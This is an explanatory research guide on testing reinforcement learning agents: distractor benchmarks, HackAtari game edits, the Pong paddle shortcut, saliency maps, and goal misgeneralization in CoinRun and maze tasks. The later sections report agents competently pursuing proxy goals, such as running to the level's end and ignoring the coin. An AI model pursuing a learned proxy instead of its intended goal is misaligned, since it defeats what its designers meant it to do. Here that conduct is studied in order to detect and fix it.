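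The reliability of a result about one trained agent depends on the number of test episodes and the number of different backgrounds, colours and camera positions among them. Training more seeds does not improve it.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

In *VIBR*, Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023) tested agents on five levels of the Distracting Control Suite, from clean images (C0) to 50 videos with strong colour and camera changes (C4). Level C2 has four videos and a scale of 0.1 for colour and camera, the same settings as the easier combined test of Stone and colleagues. But scores on the two tests are not directly comparable, because Dupuis and colleagues trained their agents on a clean and a distracted view of the same state at every step and tested them on unseen videos.

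| Protocol | Training images | Test images | Runs and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues, single distractors | Clean | One distractor at a range of strengths | 5 seeds, mean and standard error |
| Stone and colleagues, combined | Distracted, 4 or 8 videos | All three distractors at once | 5 seeds, mean and standard error |
| Hansen and Wang | Clean | New colours or new videos | 5 runs, mean and standard deviation |
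| Yuan and colleagues | One fixed scene per task | Five kinds of change | 5 seeds, mean and 95% interval |
| Dupuis and colleagues | Clean and distracted views together | Five levels, held-out videos | 4 seeds, interquartile mean |
| Park and colleagues, Control Suite tasks | Clean | Seven distractors at two strengths | 10 seeds, mean and interquartile mean with 95% intervals |

The ± values also measure different things, since Hansen and Wang report standard deviations and Stone and colleagues report standard errors. With five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so Hansen and Wang's scores look noisier than they are when compared with those of Stone and colleagues.

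The same word can also describe different tests. In the suite of Stone and colleagues, "camera" means that the camera swings around the agent, tilts and changes its distance. In the tests of Park and colleagues, it means that the point the camera aims at shifts slightly, and they say that camera rotations remain difficult for their method.

Training length also varies, and may be 500,000 environment steps in one paper and a million gradient steps in another. Stone and colleagues use an encoder with four convolutional layers, while Hansen and Wang use one with eleven. Dupuis and colleagues kept the suite's default of repeating each action eight times in the cart-and-pole task. They blame this for a surprisingly low score, because the background changes a lot between decisions.

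An average over distractors can hide an agent's failure on one of them. Park and colleagues report a mean return of 599 for TD-MPC2 on the Control Suite tasks, averaged over all seven distractors and both strengths, but its normalised score on the hard version of the background video was about 0.05. If they had tested only hard videos, the same agent would have looked like a near-total failure.

Yuan and colleagues ran eight algorithms in one codebase because small differences in implementation can change results substantially. They also warn that researchers who keep demonstrating new methods on the same few benchmarks risk overfitting their methods to those benchmarks. Scores from one protocol cannot be converted into scores from another, so a fair comparison requires rerunning the rival methods under the same conditions.

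### How to misread the result

**A video background may be too easy a test.** An agent trained with random crops scored 606 on the walking task when Hansen and Wang replaced only the sky with video, but 56 when they replaced everything behind the body. The first test alone would have made the agent look fairly robust. Their own method, SODA, fell from 768 to 381. Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that grayscale video adds little difficulty.

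An agent that ignores its camera images is perfectly robust to visual distractors. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained agents ignored the images completely on simulated robot tasks, and left those tasks out of their proposed benchmark. In Yuan and colleagues' driving tests, one algorithm kept some of its score in new weather, but they suspect that it had collapsed to producing the same distribution of actions for every image. Stone and colleagues check for this problem with a blind baseline, in which the camera points backwards and captures nothing relevant to the task. An agent that scores close to this baseline gets almost nothing from its images.

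**The distractor may hide the task.** If it does, as when a truck blocks a traffic light, a drop in performance doesn't prove that the agent learned a shortcut. Stone and colleagues made the floor transparent in most tasks so that the video would show, but kept it solid in the two tasks where a figure runs or walks, because the floor matters there. The camera follows the body in those tasks, so the floor is probably the clearest sign of the body's height and speed.

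The video_hard test removes that floor, which makes the fall from 606 to 56 ambiguous. Hansen and Wang suspect that their baseline agents relied on visual features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training and then disappear in the test. Relying on them would be a shortcut, but the missing floor could also explain some of the fall. SODA's score of 381 shows that the altered images still contain enough information to score that high. The cleanest check is to train a fresh agent on the distracted images. Success would show that the information is there, but failure could mean either that it is missing or that the agent failed to learn.

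**A weak agent can have a small gap.** Cherepanov and colleagues point out that an agent which fails in both settings loses little return between them. Dupuis and colleagues use a relative gap instead, 1 minus the distracted score divided by the clean score, but this only partly solves the problem. In the easier combined test with still distractors, plain SAC scored 94 against 265 on clean images, which is a relative loss of 65%. SAC+RAD scored 182 against 836, a loss of 78%. By this measure plain SAC is the more robust method, although it earned half as much under distraction. (These agents trained with the distractors, so the loss isn't strictly a generalization gap, but the arithmetic has the same flaw.)

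Return can also hide failures that a success rate would reveal. Under some visual changes in KAGE-Bench, the character still earned reward by moving forward but could not finish the level.

Distractors may reverse the ranking of methods. On clean images, SAC and QT-Opt with cropping were practically tied at 836 and 820, but QT-Opt led by 317 to 182 in the easier combined test with still distractors. Of the methods Park and colleagues tested, TD-MPC2 learned from the least data and had the lowest average under distraction.

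The ranking of methods can also depend on the protocol. When only the test colours changed, SAC-based methods held up better than QT-Opt-based ones. When training also included colour changes, at a scale of 0.2 and fixed within each episode, SAC+RAD kept 64% of its clean score and QT-Opt with cropping kept 92%. A clean benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which method to deploy, and so is a distracted benchmark whose training conditions differ from one's own.

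### Checklist

- Measure the clean score first, and publish it beside every distracted score.
- Change one thing at a time over several strengths, and note where the agent loses half its score. Then change everything together.
- Run a blind agent under the same settings.
- Look at the altered images. If a person can't tell from them what to do, the test is unfair.
- Keep some backgrounds out of training, and score the agent on seen and unseen ones separately.
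- To compare methods, run them all in the same code with at least five seeds each, and preferably ten.
- Record whether the agent completed the task as well as its return, and show results for each task.

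## Testing Atari agents with altered games and finding the cue they use

Atari games allow a more precise test than playing a video behind a walking robot. Each screen has a few objects that move by fixed rules, so an experimenter can change one object or rule, keep everything else the same, and see whether a trained agent can still play.

Many Atari games have built-in modes and difficulty levels that look much alike. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN for 50 million frames in each game's default setting and then tested the agent in the others. It did poorly even in settings very similar to the default. In some modes of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the score rose and then fell as training on the default mode continued, which is the usual sign of overfitting. But some modes were considerably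 more complex than the default, so a low score could mean that the agent had never learned what the new mode required.

### Editing a game through its memory

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers simplify Atari games by overwriting cells of the game's memory during play. The games' source code is not public, so the team worked out what individual cells control. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Another group of cells controls how the cars move.

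Some changes take more work, such as the "lazy enemy" variation of Pong. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, but this variation freezes it while the ball travels toward the agent. At every step, the added code compares the ball's current position with its previous one. If the ball is heading for the agent, the code writes the opponent's old height back into memory. The game stores that height in two memory cells and recomputes one of them at every step, so an edit works only in the other.

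HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games. It had grown to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games by the time of the main study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025).

Memory edits can change only what the game keeps in memory. For example, they can remove the monkeys in Kangaroo but can't move the ladders. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by rewriting more than 45 games from scratch, so that researchers can change the rules and graphics directly. PPO can train on the rewritten games for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. PPO's scores mostly fell on the altered versions of these games too.

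JAXtari's rewritten games differ slightly from the originals, and these differences are enough to stop policies from transferring directly between the simulators. Anyone auditing an agent trained on the original games should therefore use HackAtari or first retrain the agent in JAXtari.

### Scores on the altered games

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and each played 30 episodes per version.

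They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis kept 128 after removing those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. (One passage in the paper gives 134 instead.)

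The table shows some of the results, with the score on the original game followed by the score on the altered game. IMPALA here is a training algorithm that collects experience in parallel on many machines. The IMPALA network in the Sonic experiments came from the same work.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
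| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders, shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

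People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They got slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores fell sharply in most of the games.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change:

change = [(M_alt − R_alt) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

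M is the player's score and R is the score of an agent that acts at random, each measured on the original and the altered game. A random agent scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's lead over the random agent shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85%, while the human players' lead grew from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%. Even so, the human and PPO scores on the altered game were within three points of each other.

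The random baseline also has to come from the altered game. When Asterix turns into Obelix, the random agent's score rises from 219 to 2,063 because points are much easier to get. Easier points probably also explain much of the rise in the human score, from 1,358 to 20,384.

By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse. One of the ten appears to be Bowling, but that loss is doubtful. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, while the random agent's rose from 63 to 90. An earlier study put the random score on the original game at 23, so the baseline looks suspect. The other nine losses are clear from the raw scores.

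The human comparison has weaknesses too:

- Everyone played the altered game last, so some of the improvement may come from practice.
- There were only about eight players per game, and their scores varied widely. The 95% interval for the altered Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.
- The instruction screen for Freeway, which the paper reproduces, includes the line "All cars are stopped." If every player got such a description, people had a hint that the agents lacked.

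These problems make the size of the human gains uncertain, but they don't explain why DQN, which had crossed a busy road 27 times per game, could not cross even once when the traffic stopped.

IMPALA was the exception in several games. It crossed the road as often as before when the traffic was stopped, and its performance barely dropped against the frozen Pong opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way it collects data and updates its policy may be responsible, but they did not test this.

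### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Object-centric agents receive either a list of the objects on the screen, with their types and positions, or an image in which masks replace the objects' original pixels. Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes hardly affected these agents. When the player in Boxing turned red, the score of an agent that saw object masks fell from 94 to 80, while the score of PPO on pixels fell from 99 to −1.

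This robustness is partly built in, because the object information came from the game's memory, which identifies a ball the same way whatever its colour. An agent that had to detect the objects in the image could still miss a recoloured one.

Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. The mask agent coped with the frozen Pong opponent, falling only from 18 to 12, but it scored 0 instead of 33 when the Freeway cars stopped. The most robust type was SCoBots, which act through a decision tree based on relations between objects, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball. They lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. (The mask agents trained for 40 million frames rather than 200 million, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable with PPO's.)

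Part of the remaining weakness comes from representing positions as screen coordinates. In Asterix, the player collects objects that appear on several platforms. When a cauldron is five pixels to the player's right, the correct move is always the same, but the cauldron's screen coordinates differ on every platform, so the agent has to learn the move again for each one. Screen position then works like a spurious feature, because a policy can tie the correct move to a particular place on the screen.

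Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every other object. They trained the same network with and without this step on 13 Atari games. On the HackAtari variations, the agent lost 30% of its score with screen coordinates and 4% with relative coordinates.

The agent also scored higher on the original games, reaching 1.10 instead of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. The method needs an object, usually the player, that is always present and easy to locate. Derstroff and colleagues measure losses against the lowest possible score rather than a random agent's, so their 4% can't be compared with the 2025 study's figures.

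### What a drop in score shows

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results show that these policies work in a much narrower range of situations than one would expect from the original scores, but as in the distractor tests, a shortcut is only one possible cause of a drop in performance.

The simplest alternative explanation for an agent's collapse is that the altered game is harder, so simplified games make a stronger test than the built-in modes that Farebrother and colleagues used. If people do as well or better on the new version, difficulty can't explain the collapse. Ms. Pac-Man is less clear, since people in the 2025 study also got worse there. But in the smaller 2024 study, which used at least three players per game, people's average score rose on a new maze.

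As with distracted images, another check is to train a fresh agent on the altered game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues did this in 2024 with PPO agents that had 10 million frames of training:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
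| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing, player has one working arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can learn the altered game in the first four rows, so the drop must come from what the agent learned, or failed to learn, on the original. This check is also useful when people do badly. In one-armed Boxing, human players' scores fell from 0.6 to −12.8, but PPO could still learn to win.

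Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are different, because the fresh agents also scored 0. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without monkeys there is nothing to punch, and neither agent reached the baby. This failure comes from the scoring rules and a lack of exploration, so it isn't evidence that the agent misread the picture.

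A neural network can behave unpredictably on any input that differs from its training data, so recolouring an object might lower the score of an agent that was using all the right information. In that case, the drop would not be evidence of a shortcut.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. PPO scored 413 when all the bricks were red, slightly more than its usual 391, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The bricks cover far more of the screen than the paddle and ball, so the number of altered pixels can't explain the difference.

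But this result isn't evidence of a shortcut either, because an agent that fails when the ball changes shade was watching the right object. It had learned to recognise the ball by its brightness (PPO received greyscale frames), which is a perception problem. The red ball and the frozen Pong opponent both cause a near-total collapse, but for different reasons that can't be told apart from the score alone.

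A well-designed test controls for the number of pixels changed. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two changes to Breakout that alter a similar number of pixels, one to the bricks and the other to the score display and the wall above. If only one change hurts the agent's performance, the agent must depend on something specific that this change altered.

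### How saliency maps work and why they mislead

Once an agent has failed a test, the next job is to find the cue. Many researchers start with a saliency map like the ones that Song and colleagues drew for Sonic. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, compare the main ways to make one:

- Jacobian maps use the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel changed very slightly.
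- Perturbation maps blur one small patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes.
- Object maps paint over a whole object, such as an enemy, and record the change in the estimated value of each action.
- Attention maps show the weights that a network with an attention mechanism gives to each region.

All of these maps measure how strongly a region affects the output, but they don't show what information the network takes from the region or how it uses that information. Blurring a patch also produces an image that the game could never display, so the objection about unfamiliar images applies to the maps too.

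Researchers often draw conclusions from saliency maps without testing them. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on these maps. In 40 of them, researchers used the map to explain what the agent was doing, but only 3 came with any further experiment. Some couldn't be tested at all, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

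Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents trained with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO. They used rewritten versions of two games that let them change the games' state, so every image was still one the game could produce.

The best-known explanation concerns Breakout, where agents often knock a hole through one side of the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. Saliency maps highlight this tunnel, and people had concluded that the agent was aiming at it. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel wherever it went. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways and found that the highlight's strength changed with the position. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore it. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as the tunnel itself.

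In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27.

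The map was a useful hint that the display affected the agent, but it didn't show which changes to the display would do harm. It also doesn't settle whether the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, as Atrey and colleagues suggested it might, or whether the strange numbers simply disturbed the network.

The third test found almost no relation between the saliency of Amidar's enemies and their distance from the player, although to viewers the enemies had seemed to become more salient as they came close. Moving the enemies also made no clear difference to their saliency.

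Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for finding hypotheses, not for confirming them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a shortcut that saliency maps had not revealed. Maps of PPO and DQN agents playing Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles. The agents seemed to be playing sensibly, because a person would watch the same three objects.

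The clue came from SCoBots, agents that are easier to inspect because a person can read their decision trees. In one Pong position, a SCoBot chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball.

Copying the opponent's height works because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Their heights are more than 99% correlated, so the agent usually ends up level with the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be an easier cue to use than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

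Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues confirmed the idea with two altered versions of the game, one with the frozen opponent and one with an opponent that still played but was invisible. With the invisible opponent, both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible.

The invisible opponent alone would be open to the unfamiliar-image objection. The frozen one is harder to dismiss, because every object looks normal and stands somewhere it could have been in the original game. Only the link between the ball and the opponent is gone. (The combination is still new to the agent, so some doubt remains.)

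They then removed the opponent from the list of objects that the SCoBots received and trained them again. The retrained agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The original agents therefore didn't need the shortcut, because the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to play well.

The position of the opponent's paddle matters for deciding where to send the ball, so the paddle isn't a distractor in the strict sense. An encoder that kept exactly the task state would keep it. The agent's mistake is using the paddle to locate the ball, and removing the background or anything else irrelevant would not fix this.

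The shortcut is common but not universal. IMPALA scored 9 on ordinary Pong and 6 against the frozen opponent, so it probably depended on the opponent's paddle much less than the other agents did. Because another agent may not use the same cue, each trained agent needs its own test.

### Finding the cue step by step

The way to find the cue an agent uses is to change, hide or isolate one element at a time and compare returns. The procedure starts with a list of everything on the screen that could predict the right action, including counters, other characters and the agent's own position. Saliency maps and readable policies can suggest candidates, but a low saliency score doesn't rule an element out.

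Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each suspicion as a falsifiable claim that names the element, what the agent supposedly learned from it, and the resulting behaviour. For example, "The agent reads the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, so it will miss the ball when the paddle stops" can be tested in a few minutes, whereas "The agent looks at the opponent" is too vague.

Each kind of change answers a different question:

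| Change | If the return holds | If the return falls |
|---|---|---|
| Give the element false but plausible values, as with the frozen opponent | The agent probably doesn't rely on it | The agent relies on it, or the new combination disturbs the network |
| Hide the element | The agent can manage without it, perhaps by using another cue | The agent used it, or the loss of familiar pixels disturbs the network |
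| Show the element alone | The element is enough for this agent | Very little, because the picture is so unusual |

A suspected cue can be tested by changing it. Giving it a false value is usually the best place to start because the picture stays close to normal. The test is most informative when the suspected cue and the proper one would lead to different actions, as they do when the Pong ball moves and the opponent doesn't. Where possible, it is better to alter the game's state than to paint over pixels, and to keep everything else the same. For example, moving the player's character to test one thing also changes its distance from every enemy.

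A lower score after hiding a game element points to a shortcut only if the game is still playable without that element. Every Pong agent, for example, fails without the ball. Having a person play the altered game, or training a new agent on it, can show whether enough information remains to play.

One test is to show a trained agent only the suspected cue, such as a clock. If the agent still plays well, it is relying on that cue. If it fails, researchers can train a new agent on the cue alone, as Song and colleagues did with the Sonic scoreboard. If the new agent succeeds, the cue contains enough information to score well in training, but this doesn't show that the original agent used it.

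An agent might also be able to track the ball by either of two objects, in which case hiding only one would have no effect. If no single change hurts an agent that clearly fails in new settings, the next step is to alter the strongest candidate cues in pairs.

Every comparison also needs a control change of similar size somewhere harmless, and a random agent's score on the same altered game. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes within an episode don't work well for agents with memory, because they can remember the earlier ones. For these agents, it is safer to make one change at the start and keep it until the episode ends.

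## Telling a failure of perception from a wrongly learned goal

Finding the cue an agent depends on does not show whether the agent failed to perceive something or learned the wrong goal. A Breakout agent that can't recognise a red ball and a platform-game agent that runs past the prize both score badly, but only the Breakout agent has stopped playing well.

CoinRun can produce both failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues use a change in image contrast as their example of a capability failure, in which the agent's skills do not carry over to the new situation. When they moved the coin instead, the agent showed goal misgeneralization, ignoring the coin while still dodging monsters and jumping over obstacles.

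Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both kinds of failure in a three-dimensional world where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, an expert bot often showed the agent the correct order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's image upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and repeatedly lost reward, although its observations included the rewards it had just received. It scored far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1.

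The two failures need different remedies. If an agent becomes incompetent because its encoder cannot handle the new images, training on more varied images may help. An agent with the wrong goal needs training levels in which following the cue does not achieve the intended goal. CoinRun already varies the layouts and backgrounds of its levels, but this did not teach the agent to seek the coin. Improving only this agent's perception could do harm, because it would pursue the wrong goal in more places.

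### CoinRun with the coin moved

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agent started on the left, and the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right during training. When the coin was placed at random in the test, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

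Every training level rewarded getting the coin and getting to the end equally. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to get to the end because that goal requires only simple actions, mostly moving right.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels, and separated test failures in which the agent died or got stuck from those in which it reached the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the percentage rose, and random coins in just 2% of levels cut these failures to roughly a third. But agents died or got stuck more often, possibly because fetching a coin takes them past more hazards. A single success rate would have combined these opposite trends.

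Koch and colleagues also examined the critic. Across 950 images, its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall at the end permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

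Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be during training. When the coin was always at the end, the agent failed in the same way. In the recordings published as *coinrun videos*, it dodges monsters on its way to the end, then stays there without reward until time runs out. But an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

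Koch and colleagues moved the coin to any position but in only a few levels, while Shah and colleagues moved it only a short distance but in most levels. Both remedies largely worked, so the training levels apparently don't need to cover every coin position the agent will meet, as long as they break the link between the coin and the end of the level.

### Why 59% does not mean that the agent wanted the coin

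Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which seems like partial success.

The baseline is a script that ignores the image and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin 55.50% of the time, because CoinRun levels run from left to right and anything that keeps moving right will bump into many coins.

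The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the standard error on this many levels is about 0.3 points. But the trained agent also avoids lava and monsters, so it survives long enough to pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the whole gap, and they show a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

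The scripted baseline matches the agent's direction but not its skill. Shah and colleagues used a better control. They made the coin invisible and tested the same trained agent again. Its reward was nearly identical, so it had almost certainly collected the earlier coins by accident.

The baseline also affects how good a remedy looks. Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary algorithm, ACE, got the coin in 71.70% of levels. They describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beat the baseline by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63. Per 100 levels, ACE collected about 13 more coins than the standard agent and missed about 28.

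ACE also received extra information. It used images from 50 test levels, without rewards, to produce two reward functions, and a person chose between them before it trained further in the test environment. A version that optimized the average of the two functions, without the human choice, reached 65.42%.

### Mazes and the choice between cues

Koch and colleagues got the same result in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner.

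In another maze, the reward was a yellow gem at a random position, so the agent couldn't rely on location. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went for the star. Either choice fits the training data, because colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, sometimes followed by a second stage with a different object. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 test objects, recording which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

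They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

When two options have equal scores, the agent picks each half the time, and when A's score is 1 higher, it picks A about 73% of the time. For pairs held out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent.

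The agents usually followed shape over colour, the reverse of the yellow star result, so it isn't safe to assume which cue an agent will follow. Preferences from the first training stage also persisted through the second, even for features the second goal lacked. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave part of the old goal in place. Brown and Young used a single network design and trained each agent only once, so these preferences may not hold elsewhere.

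A policy can also switch between goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes one that went to the cheese in some mazes and, in others, to the corner where the cheese had been during training. A simple model that used three distances, such as the one from the corner to the cheese, predicted where the policy would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Testing the policy on only a few hand-picked mazes could have suggested either goal.

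### How many conflict levels training needs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels with a moved coin or cheese may not be enough to teach an agent the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the true goal from a proxy, such as reaching the corner. A policy that always pursues the proxy does perfectly on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible return may stop at this policy.

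For example, if only 2% of levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one and training gets within 3% of the optimal reward, the reward can't rule out the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, because the policy that training finds also depends on the network and the algorithm.

In their grid-world experiments, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough for 1% of levels to have the cheese off the dish. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

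Another method trains agents more often on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so it sees those levels more often. In the corner maze, agents trained with every version of this method learned the right goal when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which edited levels and was given the best possible return in each, succeeded in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

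The method depends on a good estimate of regret. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, a version that used past scores to estimate the best return did worse than ordinary training, because agents rarely reached a high score by chance. The method also needs some separating levels, or a way to create them, and a correct reward in those levels.

### A test that separates competence from the goal

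The CoinRun experiments suggest a procedure for other agents:

1. Measure competence without using the reward. Count how often the agent survives, gets past obstacles or reaches any plausible target, and compare this with its record on familiar levels.
2. Put the cue and the goal in different places, and record whether the agent reaches the goal, the cue or neither.
3. Repeat the test with the goal invisible, on the same levels. This gives the rate at which an agent with the same skills, but no preference for the goal, reaches it by accident.

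The invented counts below illustrate this for three agents that each got the coin in about 940 of 1,000 levels when it was at the end of the level. The test places the coin at random, and the cells count the levels in which the agent got the coin, reached the end without it, or did neither.

| Agent | Coin visible | Coin invisible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 580 / 350 / 70 | 570 / 358 / 72 |
| B | 160 / 90 / 750 | 155 / 95 / 750 |
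| C | 870 / 50 / 80 | 570 / 350 / 80 |

Judged by reward alone, A looks like a mediocre agent halfway between B and C. But A completed 930 levels one way or the other, nearly as many as before, so it is still competent. Seeing the coin raised its count by only 10 levels, or 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. It has probably learned to go to the end of the level. (The test could still miss an effect of up to 5 points or so, and more levels would narrow this down.)

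Agent C gained 30 points from seeing the coin, so it clearly learned to pursue the coin. Agent B completed only 250 levels, and we can't tell what its goal is until its competence is restored. It may also have learned the wrong goal.

Agent A's result still has two possible explanations. It may run past the coin because it perceives the coin but ignores it, or because its encoder no longer detects a coin in an unusual place. One way to find out is to freeze the encoder and train a small new output layer to predict the coin's position. If the layer can do this, the encoder still holds the information and the policy isn't using it. If it can't, the encoder needs retraining too, on levels with moved coins.

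### One phenomenon or two?

In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues nearly equate shortcut learning with goal misgeneralization. They write that shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning "is referred to as goal misgeneralization", and they give both CoinRun and the Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle as examples.

There is a good case for treating a failure caused by a spurious feature as a wrongly learned goal, because both come from ambiguity in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere, and a misleading background colour creates the same kind of ambiguity. Shah and colleagues even describe an image classifier as having a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, because it had seen wolves only in snow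 and so labelled any animal in snow a wolf.

The opposing view is that a wrongly learned goal is a different kind of failure from a failure of perception. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is in the reward function the agent seems to follow, not in its policy. Researchers can use such a goal to predict what the agent will do in places it has never seen, as Brown and Young did with their scores. A competent agent with a wrong goal can also do more damage than a confused one.

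This view requires a way to tell a goal from a set of reflexes. Koch and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a recorded path, an agent pursuing some reward function and a "device" that reacts to each observation according to a fixed table. They tried this on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths to the right square and to the wrong square each got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, while a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route got 0.0674. The calculation therefore detects goal-directed behaviour, but the reward is needed to tell whether the goal is the wrong one.

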